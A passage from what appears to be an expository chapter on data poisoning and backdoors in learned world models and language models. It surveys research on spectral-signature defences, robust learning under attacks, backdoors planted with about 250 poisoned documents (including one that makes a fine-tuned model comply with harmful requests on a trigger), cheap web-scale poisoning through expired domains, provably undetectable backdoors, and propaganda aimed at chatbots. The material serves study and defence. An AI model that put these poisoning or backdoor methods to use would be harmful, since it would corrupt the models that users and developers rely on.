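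Filtering the pictures themselves would probably miss the poisoned examples, because the mark covers a few dozen pixels out of a million and the clouds vary far more. But the mark must have a large effect inside the network, since it overrides everything else in the picture. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore applied the filter to the representation z. They trained a network on all the data, collected z for every example with a given label, and found the direction in which these representations varied most. They then removed the examples farthest from the mean in that direction and trained again. The number removed was 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expected. In their tests on small photographs, this removed the backdoor in most cases.

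Poison leaves no such signature when it is too rare. By the formula for the variance, if 5% of the "safe" pictures are poisoned and lie 10 units from the rest, they add 4.75 to the variance, but if only one picture in 10,000 is poisoned, the same distance adds 0.01. The natural variety of the pictures can also hide the poison. When the "safe" pictures include both day and night, the direction of greatest variance may separate day from night, and the program then removes unpoisoned night pictures.

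An attacker who expects the test can also avoid it. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could design poisoned examples whose representations overlapped with those of clean ones, while the backdoor still worked. A backdoor can therefore work without the large representational changes that are common in backdoors.

### Learning how the system changes

A world model has to learn how the state changes as well as how to encode it. Let sₜ be the water level on day t, in metres above normal, and suppose that

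sₜ₊₁ = a × sₜ + wₜ

with a = 0.8, so that a fifth of any excess drains away each day. The disturbance wₜ is zero unless an attacker secretly adds or removes water. The learner has a log of the levels and has to estimate a.

Suppose the log contains five days when the level started 1 metre above normal. On three of them it fell to 0.8 metres above normal by the next day, and on the other two the attacker pumped in enough water to raise it to 1.8. Least squares gives the average, a = 1.2, which describes a reservoir whose level moves further from normal every day. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives the median, 0.8, which is correct. If the attacker had acted on three of the five days, the median would have been 1.8.

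The threshold of one half comes from comparing the true a with another value that differs from it by δ. On each clean day, the other value adds |δ| × |sₜ| to the total error. On each attacked day, it can reduce the error by at most |δ| × |sₜ|. The true value therefore has the lower total error if the sum of |sₜ| is larger over the clean days than over the attacked ones. When |sₜ| is similar from day to day, this means that fewer than half the days are attacked.

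Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, prove that minimizing absolute errors recovers the rule of a linear system with many state variables exactly after a finite time, if attacks occur with a probability p below 0.5 at each step. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole history and always pushes in the same direction. The amount of data required is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − 2p)²), so an attack rate of 47% requires about nine times as much data as a rate of 40%. In their simulations, the method recovered the rule at 47% but not at 50%, where its error stopped falling. Least squares failed at every rate they tested.

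Exact recovery requires the system to follow its rule between attacks with no ordinary noise. Something must also disturb the system, because a reservoir that always stays at its normal level gives no information about a. The attacks provide this disturbance, so the log must be longer when p is very small.

The limit of one half applies to an attacker who can choose the direction of each push. If each push is equally likely to be up or down, Kim and Lavaei show that recovery is possible at any attack rate below 100%, even when the upward pushes are much larger. But an attacker who chooses the direction and acts every day can make the levels follow a different rule. For example, suppose a = 0.5 and the level starts 0.5 metres above normal. If the attacker removes 1 metre whenever the level is above normal and adds 1 metre whenever it is below, the logged levels are 0.5, −0.75, 0.625, −0.6875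 and so on. The sign changes every day, so any reasonable method would conclude that a is negative.

Fewer attacks are enough to mislead a learner who can't observe the whole state, because an attack on an unobserved part of the system may affect the readings for many steps afterwards. *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim, Fang and Lavaei, 2025) studies a learner who predicts each reading from the last τ control inputs, such as pump settings. If each step is attacked independently with probability p, the previous τ steps are all clean with probability (1 − p)^τ. This stays above one half if p is below 1/(2τ), which is 5% when τ is 10.

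Collecting more data does not reduce the remaining error, which is proportional to ρ^τ, where ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that survives each step. A longer window reduces this error, but the method then tolerates fewer attacks. The team also constructed a case in which no other method could do better, although the attacks in that case have to grow with the length of the log. In a simulated power grid where the learner could observe only some of the generators, their method had a smaller error than least squares.

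A learner can tolerate a higher attack rate if engineers can restrict where attacks enter. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) assumes that the attacker can act only through certain channels and that the learner knows how the readings depend on the state. The learner looks for a weighted combination of readings in which the latest attack appears at full strength and earlier ones cancel out, so each attack spoils about one step instead of τ. The method learns accurately if the attack rate p is below both 0.5 and 1 − ρ. For a reservoir that keeps 80% of any disturbance from one day to the next (ρ = 0.8), it could tolerate attacks on almost 20% of days.

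The same combination shows which steps were attacked. In a simulation with an attack rate of 10%, Kim and Lavaei kept only readings that followed nine apparently clean steps in a row, and ordinary least squares then worked well. Requiring only seven was not enough. This filtering discards most of the data, because nine clean steps in a row occur 39% of the time at an attack rate of 10% and only 4% of the time at 30%.

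In all three papers, the attacker disturbs the system itself, and the log of what happened is accurate. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) considers an attacker who alters the log. One false entry spoils two transitions, the one into it and the one out of it. An attacker can therefore spoil half of the transitions by altering a quarter of the log, provided no two false entries are next to each other.

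Their programs repeatedly use the current estimate of the rule to decide which entries to leave out, then estimate the rule again from the rest. In simulations with 50 variables and up to 10% of entries altered, the best of these programs became more accurate as the log grew, while least squares did not. The false entries were random extreme values, which are easier to identify than entries that form a plausible alternative history.

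Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi also prove an error bound for a related method, assuming the attacker chooses which entries to alter without looking at the log. The bound contains a term proportional to √(nε), where n is the number of variables. This term doesn't change with the length of the log if the attacker alters the same fraction of it. They give no threshold of one half.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

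In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of poison depends on its share of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

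The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team also trained some models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

They measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold difference in their share had little effect on the result.

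The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other settings:

- **A different backdoor.** The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already processed. When many of them fell into the same training step, the model needed more. The team suspects that this is because it then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.
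- **Later training.** Before release, developers usually *fine-tune* a model on a smaller set of examples of good behavior. The team poisoned this set so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones required.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team continued this training for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. The result is strong for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion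 parameters, but applying it to larger models or more complicated behavior is extrapolation.

### A trigger or a general picture

In the averaging example, the damage was proportional to ε, so 250 false records among many millions would have had almost no effect. A backdoor avoids this dilution because clean data don't contain the trigger, so every document that contains it is poisoned.

Suppose the camera network only counted labels for each kind of picture, and its training data included 10,000 correctly labelled pictures of an overfull reservoir. If an attacker adds 250 overfull pictures with the painted mark and the label "safe", every marked picture is labelled "safe" and the backdoor works. If the attacker adds the same 250 pictures without the mark, only 2.4% of the unmarked overfull pictures are labelled "safe". The attacker would need more than 10,000 such pictures to make the network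 call an unmarked overfull reservoir "safe" more often than not, and this number would grow with the number of correctly labelled pictures.

Real networks generalize between similar pictures, so the two cases are less separate than in the example. But the example explains why results on backdoors don't show how easily an attacker can change what a model has learned about the world in general. That depends on how much genuine evidence there is on the same question. A false claim about an obscure dam competes with only a handful of genuine pages, far fewer than a false claim about the boiling point of water would. Graf and colleagues studied planted comments that had no trigger. The comments shifted the preferences of small models on topics where the researchers controlled how much of the evidence was planted.

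Image–text models such as CLIP use *contrastive* training, which is multi-view training with negative examples. The two views are a picture from the web and its caption. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested attacks on a collection of 3 million such pairs. Poisoning about 300 pairs, or 0.01%, created a backdoor that made the model misclassify pictures with a small patch. Making it misclassify one particular picture, without any patch, took only three poisoned pairs, because few unaltered pairs resemble any one picture closely enough to counteract the false captions.

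Getting such small numbers of examples into public data can be cheap. Large image collections are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and control what later users download. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures.

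The same team studied Wikipedia, which many developers copy at predictable times. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of training text. That share is well over a thousand times what 250 documents represented for the 13-billion-parameter model. Both figures estimate how much text an attacker could alter, and the team did not poison any model through these routes.

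### Filters, votes and provenance

**Filters.** The variance test is unlikely to detect poison this rare. At a share of 0.00016%, poisoned examples would have to lie about 790 units from the rest to raise the variance from 1 to 2. A filter that looks for gibberish would probably catch many of the documents in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, but fluent text with a planted meaning would be harder for it to detect. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to particular prompts although the training data contained neither the prompts nor the responses. A filter that searches the data for either would find nothing.

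*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) guarantees a limit on the influence of each poisoned record added to the training data, without having to identify it. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k groups according to its content. A separate network trains on each group, and the networks vote. Since an added record goes into only one group, it can change at most one vote.

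Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of the dam, 35 for "overfull" and 15 for "safe". Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 20 by 2, so the attacker must add at least ten records to produce even a tie. Up to nine added records therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Altering an existing record can change two votes, because the new version may belong to a different group.

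Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST (handwritten digits), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Photographs are harder to classify, and each network learns from only a small part of the data, so the networks make more mistakes and the votes are closer.

This is impractical for large language models because each voting model would have too little training data. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separate models. If those models divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, each would learn from about half a billion. The guarantee also covers only whether the added documents changed the winning answer, so an answer that would have been wrong without the poison can still be certified.

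**Provenance.** Engineers can also record where each example came from and whether it has changed. A *cryptographic hash* is a short number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. If the author of an image list publishes a hash with each address, users can reject any picture that someone has replaced. This would stop the attack through expired website names, but it would also reject pictures that their owners had only resized.

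A hash can't show that the original picture or caption was accurate, and cryptographic checks on gauge readings have the same limit. Records of where the data came from are still useful after an attack is discovered. If investigators learn that an intruder controlled gauge 3 in May, the operator can remove that gauge's May readings and retrain the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

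Many users download a finished model and never handle the training data. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, lists tampered pre-trained encoders among the ways to corrupt a world model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that finding a backdoor by testing the model can be impossible in practice. Their attacker trains the model, which gives far more control than supplying some of the data.

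Their more general construction works for any model and uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether a valid signature is hidden in small details of the input. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as most internet security does. The proof doesn't cover a user who inspects the network's parameters and may notice the part that checks signatures.

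Another construction does withstand inspection, but only for simpler models, which pass the input through a layer of randomly chosen functions and train only what comes after it. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly and tampers only with the random choices. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one that wasn't tampered with, even given all the parameters and the training data. For models that use random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For random networks with one hidden layer, it assumes the same of a version of PCA in which the direction to be found involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that both problems are hard but haven't proved it.

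These theorems rule out a test that works for every model. They show that clean training data are not enough to make a model trustworthy, and that a user would also need evidence that the trainer followed the procedure and chose the random numbers honestly. They don't show that the backdoors in the experiments with poisoned data are undetectable, because those arise from ordinary training and weren't designed around a hard mathematical problem.

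An operator can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed this in 2024 for cases where the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule. For example, if the water level is a weighted sum of the instrument readings, the operator can run the model on several random sets of readings and combine the outputs to get the level for today's readings. The model never receives today's readings, so a trigger hidden in them has no effect. The method requires the true relation to be close to linear or to have some other known structure, which the relation between a photograph and the water level lacks.

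## When the false data are consistent or in the majority

The median and the variance filter work only when false records are in the minority. Language models learn from web text that often contradicts itself, and on some questions most of the answers in that text may be wrong. The models still give the correct answer surprisingly often. One proposed explanation is that true answers are easier to compress than false ones.

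### Why a true rule might beat scattered errors

Suppose the dam's old notebooks list two volumes for each of 1,000 water levels, one correct and one wrong, with no sign of which is which.

If a model gives a text the probability p, a program can use the model to store that text in −log₂ p bits. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the model M with the lowest total

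L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D once the model is known.

All the correct volumes follow from one formula, which takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. If each wrong volume is picked at random from 16 values, it takes 4 bits to store, so all 1,000 take 4,000 bits. A model with limited capacity would learn the formula and leave out the errors. But if a clerk calculated all the wrong volumes with one wrong formula, that formula also takes about 200 bits, so compression gives the model no reason to prefer the correct one.

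Even with random errors, this argument doesn't show that a model favors the truth. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the notebooks gives the correct volume a probability of 50% and each of the 16 wrong ones about 3%. The correct volume is the most probable answer only because the other 50% is spread over so many wrong ones.

### Testing the argument on paired corpora

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

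Researchers often test such models by checking whether they give the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. A model that only reproduces frequencies passes this test whenever the errors vary, as in the notebook example. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all listed errors)

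A model that reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many kinds of error there are. The table shows the average share over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors, counting all possible errors | Random errors, counting only the one in the corpus | One false rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
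| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

Models with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 9 percentage points more often than correct solutions appeared in the corpus. Counting only the error in the corpus would have put this advantage at nearly 28 points. With a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, models of this size gave correct solutions 59.4% of the time.

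Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't show a preference for errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the share of probability on correct solutions was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

The correct solutions had no advantage at any size against a single false rule. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Results were similar with real text. After training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had consistent substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France", the models ranked the original paragraph above the altered one in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

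If a false rule is more common than the true one, the models prefer the false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred it in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a 36% share at 86 million parameters, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

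People who use a model usually see only its most probable answer, so they can be more likely to see the correct one when the probability of error is split among many different wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while models trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. This difference alone doesn't show that either model is biased toward the truth.

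### Errors with a pattern the model can learn

Krestnikov also tested errors that follow a pattern more complicated than a single rule. In most of these corpora, each wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset, and the corpora differed in how the offset was chosen. The share was always calculated over the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem, except for the single false rule, which allows only one. The models in this test had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

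| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, in a way the models didn't learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the models could learn which error to expect. But a score below 50% doesn't show that they preferred the false answer, since they may have been less sure of the arithmetic and spread probability over the other wrong answers. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that one last digit determined in the corpus, the correct answer had 65% of the probability in the 474-million-parameter models.

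Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that these experiments show an effect of compression. An earlier version relied on corpora in which each wrong answer came from one of several false rules, chosen at random. With two rules instead of one, models ranked the correct answer first 79% of the time, up from 47%. Krestnikov had attributed this to the extra information needed to store which rule applied to which problem. But the correct answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so it ranked first more often only because two wrong answers split the rest.

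Another experiment used a single false rule with between 1 and 64 stored constants. If compression were the cause, longer false rules should have given the correct answer a larger share. At 86 million parameters, the share instead fell from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64. The 55.6% figure is also an exception to the main result, because a single false rule did worse there. That rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

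The work is a single-author preprint, and its best-controlled results come from artificial mathematics. The advantage over random errors is also less certain than it looks. On problems outside the training data, it appeared clearly only in models with at least 418 million parameters, and a model of nearly the same size with an older design barely showed it. The evidence that training doesn't filter out a consistent false rule is stronger, because that result held for nearly every corpus and model size tested.

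### Four equally plausible worlds

A learner that can't rely on training to favor the truth needs another way to handle data that are mostly false. Suppose 1,000 records each give the water level on a random day of one year, and only 250 are genuine. The genuine levels have a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. An adversary writes the other 750 records as three groups of 250, with means of 34, 37 and 43 metres and the same standard deviation.

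Any of the four groups could be the honest one. The data are the same in all four cases, so a method that returns one average can be right in only one of them. The best a program can do is return all four averages.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study *list-decodable* problems, for which an efficient program can return at most m answers, at least one of them within a stated error of the truth. The list can be short because, if a share α of the records is honest, each candidate answer needs support from at least a share α of the records. If the candidates are far enough apart that no record supports two of them, there can be at most 1/α candidates, or four when α is a quarter.

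An adversary who spreads the false records over more values makes the list shorter. If the 750 false records form ten groups of 75 instead of three groups of 250, none of the ten is large enough to be the honest group, and only 40 metres stays on the list. To add another value to the list, the adversary has to make at least 250 records agree on it.

False records can also lie so close to the honest ones that a program can't separate them, which makes the correct entry on the list less accurate. Charikar and colleagues prove that the error is at most about σ/√α, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where σ is the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of records that are honest. With σ = 0.5 metres, σ/√α is 1 metre when a quarter of the records are honest and 5 metres when 1% are.

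### Choosing from the list with verified records

In *semi-verified* learning, the learner also has a few records that someone has checked. For the reservoir, these could be tape measurements on randomly chosen days. Since the four candidate averages are 3 metres apart and the honest levels have a standard deviation of only 0.5 metres, a single measurement would almost always be closest to the correct average.

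Charikar and colleagues expect that about log m verified records are enough to choose from m candidates. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, and each of the 999 false ones disagrees with the truth on half of all yes-or-no facts. Checking a random fact then eliminates about half of the false worlds that remain. After 20 checks, the expected number of false worlds left is 999/2²⁰, or about 0.001.

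Small lies are harder to exclude. If a false world differs from the true one on only 1% of facts, 100 random checks will miss the difference 37% of the time. An adversary who knows which facts people can check can avoid detection by lying only about the others.

Choosing from the list doesn't make its entries more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier programs produced only rough lists, so learners that used verified data to choose an entry also had large errors.

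Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that learning is possible with a very small honest share if each source reports on several facts. In reservoir terms, the level on each past day was either "high" or "normal", and each log covers r randomly chosen days. A share α of the logs is honest, and an honest log gets each day wrong with probability p. With enough logs and a few verified days, a program can recover the state on nearly all days if

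α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ

To see why, suppose each log covers two days and honest logs make no mistakes, so the threshold is one quarter. For any two days, a log can report high–high, high–normal, normal–high or normal–normal. If exactly a quarter of the logs are honest, the adversary can divide the rest equally among the three false reports. All four reports then appear equally often, so the logs contain no information about the truth.

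If 30% of the logs are honest, the true report for any pair of days has a share of at least 30%, so the program can exclude any report with a smaller share. Each pair has four possible reports, so at least one must have a share of 25% or less and can be excluded. Suppose that for every pair, high–high and normal–normal each have 30% and the two mixed reports each have 20%. Excluding the mixed reports leaves two possible histories, one in which every day was high and one in which every day was normal, and one verified day is enough to choose between them.

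If each log covers ten days, the threshold falls to 1/1,024 when honest logs make no mistakes, and to about 1/357 when they have a 10% chance of getting each day wrong. The number of verified days doesn't depend on the total number of days. But the number of logs must be on the order of nʳ for n days and r days per log, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 days and ten days per log.

The theorem also assumes that honest sources report on randomly chosen facts. Writers on the web choose their own topics, so even if most of the web is honest, there may be no honest pages about a particular claim.

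### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Coordinated websites can supply many false records that agree with one another. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was meant to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They also reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

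People call this tactic *LLM (large language model) grooming*. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the claim and found a much lower rate. The table compares their audit with NewsGuard's, using NewsGuard's detailed figures as reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, with answers from April |
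| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Wording | Innocent, leading and malicious | Direct questions with a request for sources |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Leading and malicious prompts encourage a chatbot to repeat a claim, while a plain question about whether it is true invites a correction. The claims also differed, since only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report separately that 48% of answers debunked the claims, but outsiders can't check the classification without the full prompts and rules.

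The 5% figure is also uncertain. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to four copies of each chatbot in each of two cities, and the copies usually agreed. The 416 answers therefore provide little more evidence than 52 would, one for each combination of question and chatbot. Companies have since replaced the models in both audits, so neither audit gives a current rate.

In August 2025, NewsGuard's *Reports* found false claims in more than one third of answers to prompts about the news, nearly double the earlier rate. The new rate covers false claims on news topics in general, so it doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence.

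### Search results and learned beliefs

A false claim can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot may find the claim on a page while searching the web, which is called *retrieval* and resembles receiving a falsified reading. The model may also have learned the claim from poisoned training data.

Sadeghi and Blachez's summary refers to the data that chatbots retrieve, although many accounts describe the network as poisoning training data. The audits also provide better evidence about retrieval than about training. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, and no invented web addresses. Copilot, which can search the web, gave 28 of the 34. Only four of the answers used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third presented the sites as one side of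 conflicting reports.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Its answers to the same question also varied more than those of the other chatbots, so unstable guesses may explain some of these errors. The audit can't show whether training contributed to them. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help to separate the effect of training from that of search results.

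Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links mainly to *data voids*, topics with little credible coverage. All of the links appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims, and none in answers to the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

Suppose a network has published 100 false pages on a topic, and a search returns ten pages on that topic at random. If there are also 10,000 honest pages, the search returns an average of 0.1 false pages. In a void with only two honest pages, it returns an average of 9.8. Real search engines rank pages instead of choosing at random, but they too can return only the honest pages that exist.

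This pattern is weak evidence against grooming, because large numbers of false pages would have the most effect where there are few accurate ones. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes earlier research in which data voids are the targets of grooming rather than an alternative explanation. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit voids on purpose, but they consider it unlikely here because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the topic. The audit doesn't directly test this argument about the network's strategy.

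Evidence that the network has affected training is weaker still. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages link to the network's sites, but this shows only a possible route into training data. Some developers already take precautions; *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering state propaganda out of the model's Russian-language training data.

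### State media in the training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media influence models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data, and further training on this material made models more favorable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial chatbots gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English.

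The training experiment supports a causal link because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. The comparison between languages is less direct evidence, since Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways. Both studies measure how favorable the answers are, not whether they are false.

A government's influence probably depends on how much other text there is in the same language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large public collection of training text, for articles from state media. In 2025, these made up 0.19% of the English pages. In the multilingual part of the collection, they made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those came from outlets whose content the state controls. A model that learns Uyghur from this collection therefore gets about 10% of its Uyghur pages from state-controlled outlets.

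State media also affect the answers models give from retrieved text. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models a country's state media articles about a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments often publish for foreign audiences.

Among the English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but an older classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The sharpest change began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li, Haider and colleagues think this probably happened because publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Like the gauges that failed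 during floods, these sources are not missing at random, and the share of state-controlled reporting in the training data can grow even if governments don't publish more.

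## Testing whether a learned model follows the world

Training doesn't remove a consistent falsehood, so engineers have to test the finished model. The table ranks the main tests roughly by how strongly a pass indicates that the model follows the state, strongest first. Tests of conservation laws and calibration come last because they check narrower properties.

| Test | What a pass shows | How a wrong model can pass | Is the true state needed? |
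| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out observations | The model forecasts readings | The readings change slowly, or share one error | No |
| Task success | Its decisions work on that task | The controller makes up for bad forecasts | No, only a score |
| Probe | z contains information about the state | The model's forecasts are still wrong | Yes |
| Rollout | Forecasts of z match later values of z | z leaves out most of the state | No |
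| Transfer | The model applies the state to new questions | The questions avoid what it has wrong | Yes |
| Conservation law | Forecasts obey a physical law | The model predicts that nothing changes | Partly |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities match frequencies | The model always states the long-run average | For a sample |

### Held-out observations and task success

The most common test compares forecasts with *held-out* observations, which engineers kept out of training. A model can easily score well when the observations change slowly. Suppose the water level has a standard deviation of 1 metre over the year but typically changes by 1 cm in an hour. A model that always repeats the last hourly reading has an error variance of about 0.0001 m², so it explains about 99.99% of the variance without representing rain or pumps. Engineers therefore need to compare forecasts with this *persistence*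 baseline.

Sequence models can also score well with no information about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 disks, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

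The team then trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between places in Manhattan. Each route was a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without receiving the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks produced for new pairs of places were valid.

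Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned a map by comparing pairs of routes. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both, and the *compression* score measures whether it does. The *distinction* score measures whether it allows different continuations after routes that lead to different situations.

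| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Varied shortest | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

These faults mattered when the team forced detours. With a 1% chance of a random legal turn at each step, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%. With a 10% chance, that fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were random, probably because its training data had covered far more of the city. But even this network's routes implied a map with streets in physically impossible directions. When the team added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own mistakes, the map implied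 by those routes was much closer to the real one.

### What a probe can measure

Engineers train a probe on some of the records of z for which they know the true state, and measure its error on the rest. Each continuous recording has to go entirely into one group or the other, since neighboring moments are nearly identical.

A successful probe shows that z contains something related to the quantity, but the relation may be indirect. If the water level and the temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in the records, a probe can explain 81% of the variance in the level even if z contains only the temperature. Testing the probe on cold days with high water would reveal this.

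Even when z contains the quantity, the model may not use it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if a probe can read several descriptions of the state from z, it can't show which of them the model relies on. Probe results also depend on how the state is labeled. In the board game Othello, earlier researchers got different results when they labeled disks as black or white than when they labeled them as the current player's or the opponent's, although both labelings describe the same board.

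### Two conditions for a faithful model

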